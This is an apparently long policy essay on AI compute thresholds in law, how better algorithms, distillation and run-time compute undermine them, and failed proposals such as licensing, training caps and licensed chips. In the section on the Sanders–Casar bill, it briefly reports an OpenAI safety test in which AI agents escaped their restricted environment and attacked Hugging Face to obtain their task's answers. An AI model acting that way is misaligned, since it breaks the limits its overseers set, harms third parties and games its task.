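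The dates when people adopted their views are more useful evidence of whether funding influenced them. Matheny asked senators to consider tracking AI hardware the month before Open Philanthropy's first listed gift to RAND, and proposed reporting thresholds in the month of the gift. The earlier request is evidence against the gift having prompted his interest in compute. But he had already run a centre funded by the same donor, so a fair test would need to establish what he thought about computing hardware before 2019.

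Neither Cruz's letters nor the Washington Examiner's reporting cites an email or grant agreement in which a donor asked for a particular finding. Such a document would be close to conclusive evidence that a donor tried to influence the research. The public grant pages are summaries, and the full agreements and correspondence could contain more.

Researchers could also check whether fellows change the offices they join by comparing offices that got a Horizon fellow with offices that tried to get one and failed. Most fellows receive several offers, so some offices miss out. This comparison is fairer than one with all other offices, because an office that wants an AI fellow probably cares about AI already. If the offices that got fellows went on to sponsor many more compute bills than those that failed, that would be decent evidence that the fellows made a difference. It would not establish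 that they were serving a donor, since a well-informed assistant might have the same effect.

Agency records are the easiest to get. Every assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act needs a written agreement that states its goals and who pays, and journalists can request these agreements, as the Washington Examiner did for Buchanan. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, where many of the fellows have worked. Only Banks's office could release the drafts of the GAIN AI Act that would show whether the office's fellow wrote any of the text.

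## Whether the thresholds still pick out the right models

The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP both date from late 2023 and remain unchanged in the laws that use them. Developers have since put much more compute into their largest models, so more models pass each threshold, and it can cover too many. They have also learned to get the same abilities from much less compute, so the same threshold can also miss capable models.

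### How many models pass

When European negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 was the only model in Bas's list above it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, counted about 20 at the end of 2024, and a list by Epoch AI had 33 by mid-2025. Two forecasts, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect much larger numbers:

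| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | About 20 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Start of 2027 (Epoch AI's forecast) | – | About 30 |
| End of 2028 (GovAI's forecast) | 103 to 306 | – |
| Start of 2030 (Epoch AI's forecast) | – | Over 200 |

In March 2024 Clark predicted that the European Union would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems than it anticipated". He was right about the number of models, since the Commission had described the threshold as capturing GPT-4 and probably Gemini. The number of companies has grown less. Twelve developers made all 33 models, and The Future Society had already expected a top tier of about ten in its 2023 blueprint. Clark also guessed that the French company Mistral had exceeded the threshold, and Epoch AI estimates that its Mistral Large model is just above it, at 1.1 × 10^25.

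Many of these figures are rough. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its compute from its test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the European threshold. Epoch AI names another 22 models that may have passed that threshold.

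The two models above 10^26 are Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, less than 16 months after President Biden signed his order, so the White House had roughly succeeded in setting a threshold just above existing models. But President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, before any publicly known model passed the threshold.

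South Korea's science ministry said in September 2025 that no model in the world had reached 10^26 operations. By then, Epoch AI had published a high-precision estimate that put Grok-3 at more than four times that amount. The ministry may have counted only figures that developers had confirmed. If so, a company could avoid being covered by the law for some time by not publishing its figures.

The mid-2025 list predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which led Epoch AI's capabilities index in September 2026. Epoch AI has estimated that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

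### Better algorithms

Training compute is a steady guide to ability only if training methods stay the same, and they have improved quickly. The effect on a threshold depends on how long it takes for the compute needed for a given ability to halve:

compute needed now = compute needed then ÷ 2^(months passed ÷ months per halving)

*The Closing Window* gives estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls, ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the threefold rate, it halves roughly every eight months. There are 38 months, or 4.75 halvings, between October 2023 and December 2026, so an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would now take about 4 × 10^24, which is less than half the European threshold.

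The most recent estimate gives almost the same answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined three estimates of training efficiency with one of how fast the compute needed to *run* a model at a fixed test score has fallen. Together they imply that the compute needed halves about every nine months, which puts today's figure at 5 × 10^24, with a range from 2 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^25. However, Tadepalli was mainly studying the compute needed to run finished models, and a threshold depends on the compute needed to train them.

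Some estimates for training are much higher. In February 2026 Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guessed that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how fast developers match an ability that someone else has already reached.

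| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 becomes by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 5 × 10^24 |
| Halving every eight months | 2.8-fold | 4 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 7 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | About 60-fold | 3 × 10^20 |

The last figure is not credible over three years. At the speed Meta reported, one server with eight H100s could perform that many operations in about a day, and nobody can train a model better than GPT-4 that way. Ho doubts even the tenfold rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would mean a million-fold gain between two designs that are not very different.

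Ho thinks much of the measured progress comes from better data, including data written by other models. A model trained with little compute may therefore depend on one that passed the threshold. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment, replacing an older type of network with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. A developer working far below the threshold would then benefit less than the average rate of progress suggests.

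Better algorithms seem to call for a lower threshold if the aim is to catch dangerous models, but a threshold meant to cover only the leading models has to rise as training runs grow. *The Closing Window* argues that regulators must lower the threshold once a dangerous model needs less compute than it specifies, and that controlling compute would probably stop working if one consumer graphics card were enough. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year since 2023, a threshold that rose at the same rate would now be about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. Tadepalli's estimate puts a threshold that tracked a fixed level of ability at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3,000 times lower.

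Legislators therefore have to decide what the threshold is for before they can update it. The European definition refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold. If a law is meant to address a fixed danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, that suggests lowering it. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that it was not obvious whether thresholds should go up or down. They thought regulators should raise a threshold if the models above it turned out to be fairly safe, or if it began to burden small developers.

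The pace could also change as AI does more of the research. In 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress keeps accelerating even with no additional computing power or human researchers. Tadepalli warns that the data are too noisy to treat that share as a probability. A fixed schedule for lowering a threshold could still fall behind quickly.

### Ability gained after pre-training

Developers have recently made models much more capable through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. They use it to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an advance on some tests as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all modern language models.

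This has loosened the link between training compute and ability at the frontier. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. It lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 was below the 10^26 threshold that California, New York and South Korea use, though probably above the European one. The GPT-4.5 figure is imprecise, so GPT-5 may have crossed 10^26 after all, and Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the opposite case, Grok 4. Its developers pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

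Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the computing power used in pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total. The most they had seen it add in a language model was 14 per cent. Their advice was sensible in 2024, but following it now would leave out much of the training that makes a model capable. The European Union and California avoid this problem by counting later training as well.

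Neither law counts the compute a model uses when it runs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute on each answer usually cuts the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. Within limits, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then match one trained with 10^26.

The developer or user pays for this with every answer. At the training speed and rental price used earlier, a 1,000-token answer from the largest Llama 3 model costs about a tenth of a cent, and the same answer with 1,000 times as much compute costs about a dollar. That would be far too expensive for a free service with millions of users, but an attacker who needs only a few good answers could easily afford it.

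### Building on an existing model

A developer can also save compute by starting from a model that already exists. Pistillo and Villalobos looked at three ways to do this and proposed a rule for each:

| Method | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on selected data | About 2% better performance once the extra compute reaches 14.4% of the original | Count it above 15% |
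| Distillation and similar reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an existing one | Saves up to about 10 times | Allow for the saving when calculating the total |
| Expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | Saves 20% to 76% | Allow for the saving when calculating the total |

Distillation looks like the most serious loophole. If it cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten, a model distilled with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could be as capable as one trained from scratch with 2 × 10^26, but the distilled model would fall below California's threshold. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the compute.

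The proposed rules would be hard to apply. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings. A law that multiplied a distilled model's compute by ten would substitute a guess for a number developers can calculate. Pistillo and Villalobos also want regulators to count run-time compute, but a company that releases a model openly cannot know how long other people will run it.

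New York's legislature chose a simpler solution. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs* that the RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a model above the threshold, so no one had to estimate how much compute distillation saves. A bill in Arizona copied the idea. In March 2026, wording from California's law, which does not address distillation, replaced much of New York's.

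### Hooker's critique and the first-filter defence

Sara Hooker had raised the general problem in July 2024 in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She doubted that training compute was a good measure of risk and expected thresholds to become obsolete quickly. In a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, she wrote that many large improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP".

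Heim and Koessler answered that the paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They agreed that compute is a crude measure of ability and an even cruder one of risk. They wanted to use it only as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine most of the safeguards. Like Anderljung and colleagues, they wanted a filter that works before anyone can test the model. They also thought developers would gain little by staying below the threshold, because a model trained with less compute is generally less capable and less risky.

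This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since those models would mostly face notification and tests. It is a weaker answer to Hooker's examples of capable models below the line, because those models never reach the tests. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the threshold gradually, but the GPT-5 case suggests that a leading developer can drop back under a threshold with a single new model.

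Compute thresholds still help governments spot new dangers early, because the first model with a dangerous ability will probably come from a company that trains very large models. Thresholds are less useful for controlling the ability once it has spread, since others may soon be able to copy it cheaply.

### Regulating developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers as companies rather than regulating individual models. A covered company could not escape its duties by distilling a model or moving compute from training to run time. The rules could also apply to the company's security and to models it uses only internally.

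The main weakness of a company-based rule, as California's expert report had pointed out, is that a small company can build a powerful model. More small companies will be able to do so as training gets cheaper. The rule would also cover a large firm whose models are unremarkable, although such a firm could afford to comply.

California's revenue test applies this idea only in part, because it spares some small companies but doesn't cover any model that the compute threshold misses.

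### How lawmakers have adjusted

Legislators had at least one chance to deal with better algorithms directly. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on standard tests as one trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. The final bill dropped this clause, which would have kept the law tied to a level of ability as the compute needed to reach it fell. The clause would also have required developers to predict test scores before training, which is much harder than estimating compute from parameters and tokens.

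A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology, in force since January 2025, uses several thresholds. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that it prohibits certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological data. Investors must also notify the Treasury of some deals involving systems above 10^23. Having several thresholds makes an error in any one of them matter less, because the government still learns about systems just below the ban.

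The European Commission has not yet changed its 10^25 threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and European governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The JRC, the Commission's science service, has proposed a way to measure a model's "reach" as a further criterion. This could help officials designate popular models below 10^25, but they could hardly measure a model's reach before its release.

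### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not use compute. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

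The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licence or approval.

Capability tests measure the danger directly, so they can pick out a small, distilled or unusually efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. Better algorithms do not make the tests obsolete, though officials have to keep them difficult enough. Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to a particular score and for attackers to learn which abilities worry the government most.

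Developers lose predictability in exchange. A company can calculate its training compute before buying chip time, but it cannot know in advance how its model will score on a secret test. Outsiders cannot check whether the NSA set the threshold sensibly or applied it equally to competing companies. These problems matter less while the framework is voluntary. If Congress attached fines to the designation, companies would have a strong argument that they could not know what the law required.

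The tests also cover only cyber capabilities, so they could miss a model that is dangerous for biological reasons. The government also relies on developers to come forward, which foreign companies that release their models openly have little reason to do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open model, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability.

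The order includes the second stage of Heim and Koessler's design, testing, but not the first, a compute threshold. Officials could use a threshold to decide which developers to approach, then use the classified tests to determine which models matter.

### Whether the researchers' caveats reached the law

Nearly every text addresses the warning that thresholds go out of date, but only weakly. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to update its conditions regularly, the European Commission can amend its figure, and California reviews its definitions every year. None of these laws includes the automatic adjustment that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023. Someone must decide on each change, which is difficult when companies want the threshold raised and safety researchers want it lowered.

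The warning about dangerous models below the threshold had more varied results. The European Act comes closest to using compute as a first filter, because it lets the Commission designate such models and lets providers above the threshold argue that theirs is an exception. Biden's order had a lower threshold for biological models. The opening findings of California's SB 53 say that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed", but the rest of the law does nothing about these models.

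These matches are weak evidence that lawmakers took the caveats from research. *Frontier AI Regulation* came out before the order and the final European text, but legislators often add review powers to laws on technology without advice from anyone. Heim and Koessler published too late to influence either text. California's finding could have come from the research, but Newsom had made the same point about small models when he vetoed SB 1047.

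In the first formal review, due by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definition of a frontier model still reflects technological developments, the scientific literature and accepted standards. Anthropic called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed the law, but also warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models.

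## Compute proposals that did not become law

A list of adopted rules cannot show why they succeeded, because failed proposals may have had the same advantages. Some proposals came close to adoption, including SB 1047, which reached the governor's desk, and rules on developers' reports and cloud customers that BIS proposed but never finalized. Five others stopped earlier: licences for developers, caps on training compute, chips that need a renewed licence to keep working, an international register, and a British law on frontier AI.

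### Licences for frontier developers

Unlike a reporting duty, a licensing requirement lets a government refuse permission. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed several ways to enforce safety standards, including licences to deploy frontier models and potentially to develop them.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. IBM's witness at the same hearing opposed a new agency and wanted to regulate particular uses of AI instead. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, released a one-page framework that would require companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, companies would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment,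 data governance and incident reporting.

The framework gives no compute figure, and nothing in its wording suggests that the senators took the idea from research rather than from Altman. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), but the year ended without a licensing bill. One difficulty, according to CSET, was that officials would first have to define the safety, responsibility and harm that a licence was supposed to cover. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* urged lawmakers to write the licences into law. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell also planned a licensing bill, according to a Politico report summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

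The most complete text came from Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would work much like a licence:

1. The developer tests the model with an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, and sends in the results.
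2. The head of the office may open a review, which must finish within 90 days.
3. If the model poses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks that the developer has not sufficiently reduced, the official may prohibit its deployment.
4. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill is closer to Jeff Alstott's 2023 recommendations than Executive Order 14110 was. It includes security standards for model weights, customer identification and a power to hold back unsafe models, although it requires identification only for foreign customers and model reviews only before deployment. Its findings also cite the September 2023 hearing at which Alstott testified. This is fairly good evidence that research reached the drafters, though he was not the only witness. The drafters took the bill's definition of a large data centre, 10^20 operations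 per second, almost unchanged from the order.

A model is covered only if it "is accessible to users in the United States", but the review is supposed to happen before release, so a developer could have argued that an unreleased model was not covered.

Romney was about to retire when he introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended 15 days later. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal tried a different approach with S. 2938, which is now in the U.S. Senate. It would start a federal evaluation programme and require a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. President Trump's order of June 2026 ruled out a mandatory licence under its own testing framework.

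### Caps on training compute

A compute threshold attaches duties to large training runs, whereas a cap forbids them. The best-known call for a halt, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter used GPT-4 as the yardstick, as Blumenthal and Hawley did. That limit would have been hard to enforce because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.

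Three years after the letter, in March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, shows that its findings quote the letter at length. The letter called for a pause on training the largest models, but the drafters used it to support restricting the supply of computing power for every purpose. This looks like research and advocacy used as ammunition, in Weiss's sense. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

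Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill uses a compute figure only for a temporary pause. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI systems as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. Work on them would stop immediately and could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems, so the bill also revives licensing.

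The permanent ban depends on what a system can do, regardless of how much compute went into it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, gives no compute figure. It describes a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and on systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

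The sponsors may have borrowed the 10^25 threshold from the European Union, though the matching figure is weak evidence of this. In Europe, a developer that passes the threshold has to notify the Commission and test the model, while the American bill would require the developer to stop. Twelve developers had passed 10^25 by mid-2025, and a training run of that size cost only about $10 million in chip rental at 2024 prices, so the pause would affect far more than the three or four leading laboratories.

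ITIF (2026) criticized the bill, saying a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) focused on the bill's six "precursor" traits, any one of which would make a system illegal to develop or possess. One is the capacity to automate AI research, and the sponsors said in their own press release that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right, the bill would outlaw leading models already in use, whatever their training compute. This is a serious drafting problem, and a compute threshold would at least let developers know in advance whether their systems would be illegal.

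Even some people worried about superintelligence had reservations about the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said that others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. But several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill.

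Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the sponsors' announcement referred to an OpenAI safety test in which more than a thousand of the company's AI agents broke out of their restricted environment. The agents then attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers to their assigned task. On 5 November, METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The next day, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. METR's estimate may have affected the timing of the post, but it cannot have given Casar the idea, because the September bill already listed automated AI research as a precursor trait.

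The bill still faced "long odds" in the Republican Congress, the Associated Press reported (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It will lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and he thinks it could attract Republicans. This ban would not need a compute cap.

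### Chips that need a renewed licence

A government could also enforce a cap through the chips themselves. *Secure, Governable Chips*, the 2024 CNAS report, considered hardware that limits what its owner can compute. One version would work like a prepaid meter:

1. The manufacturer builds a counter into each chip, along with a key for checking the regulator's digital signature.
2. The regulator signs a licence that allows one particular chip a set number of operations.
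3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until its owner loads a new licence.

At the speed Meta reported, a licence for 10^21 operations would last an H100 about 29 days. A training run of 10^26 operations would need 100,000 such licences, which the regulator could refuse to issue. The chip would not need an internet connection, which is an advantage over location checks by ping.

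The technology was not ready, however. The owner has physical access to the chip and could spend months trying to reset the counter. BIS can attach conditions to export licences, so it might be able to require such chips for sales abroad, but it has no similar power over sales within the United States.

Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches, and a chip that stops working without a foreign government's permission would be hard to sell to anyone with an alternative. The idea came closest to law in the original Chip Security Act, which included a study of workload verification that the sponsors later dropped. Representative Bill Foster's planned bill on licensed chips is now the idea's best chance of becoming law.

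### An international register

Shavit's inspection scheme depended on an international register of chips, and Sastry and colleagues listed such a register as a possible mechanism. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) went further and proposed that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training. Because the two countries do not trust each other, the plan depends on verification, and inspectors could hardly verify the limits without knowing where the chips were.

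An international register of new AI chips would be technically simple to keep, though it would miss chips already sold. No law or treaty lets an international body demand the information, and no government has sponsored a register. The closest any country came was the 2023 US executive order, which required reports on computing clusters, but those reports went only to the US government.

Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 was a chance to discuss inspections. Roll Call reported that Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". But President Trump told the United Nations that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever won superintelligence would win. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make international agreements official American policy, but would not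 itself create a register.

Supporters of a cap are in a difficult position because critics of an American pause say it needs China's agreement, and the president rejects the kind of international control that would make such an agreement enforceable.

### The United Kingdom's promised bill

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, repeated the aim but did not include a bill. Ministers later said they would make companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. The previous Conservative government had suggested using training compute and capability tests together to decide which developers a future law would cover, so the drafters already had a proposal for a compute threshold to draw on.

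The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay because ministers wanted a broader bill that also dealt with copyright. The government had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

### What the failures rule out

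| Proposal | Was the technology ready? | Did an existing power cover it? | Cost to companies | Sponsor and vehicle | Event that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Partly; officials lacked agreed standards | Disputed | Delayed releases, and possibly a refusal | Senators from both parties; no vehicle | ChatGPT's success |
| Compute caps | Yes for counting, less so for checking | Disputed | An end to the largest training runs | Sanders and Casar; no vehicle | The Hugging Face attack |
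| Chips with renewable licences | No | Possibly, for exports | New designs and lost foreign customers | Foster plans a bill | Chip smuggling cases |
| International register | Yes for new chips | No | Paperwork and disclosure | None | Xi's visit to Washington |
| British bill | Yes | No | Probably small | The government, which controlled the timetable | Labour's 2024 election victory |

The chip scheme failed because the technology was not ready, which was also part of the difficulty with a register. The other proposals failed for different reasons. A compute cap uses the same calculations that European providers already make, and the British bill would mostly have made existing practice compulsory.

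Most of these proposals also did not fail for lack of a policy window or a sponsor. Licensing had public attention and was backed by senators from both parties and OpenAI's chief executive. The British government had a majority of more than 150 seats and did not need to attach its bill to other legislation. American sponsors did lack a larger bill to carry their proposals, but that may be a result of weak support as much as a cause of failure, since congressional leaders choose what goes into the defence bill.

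A lack of existing legal powers better explains why these proposals did not become law. American officials imposed chip controls and reporting duties quickly because Congress had already given them powers they could use, or plausibly claim to use. Experts disagreed over whether the Defense Production Act would let a president block a model, and no existing power covered an international register. But the European Union, California and New York all passed new laws, so the lack of an existing power slows a proposal but does not necessarily stop it.

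Politicians' fear of losing AI business or falling behind China is the explanation that best fits the record. It fits the British delay, Trump's opposition to international control and the resistance to a pause. It also helps explain why chip export controls succeeded despite costing Nvidia billions, since supporters expected the controls to preserve the American lead. The evidence is not conclusive, because opponents of almost every AI law, including those that passed, warn about competition. Company opposition alone is a weaker explanation. Cappelletti reports that in 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for more government oversight while Trump resisted it, although this does not mean they supported a ban.

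These five cases are also an unrepresentative sample of failures. Four of them are easy to find because a politician took them up, at least in part. A proposal that no legislator noticed usually leaves only a paper, and a company's private objection may leave no record at all. If most failed proposals never had a sponsor, the table omits those failures and makes sponsors look less important than they probably are. A fairer test would start with a list written before anyone knew the results, such as Sastry and colleagues' twelve mechanisms, and follow every item, including those that no government discussed.
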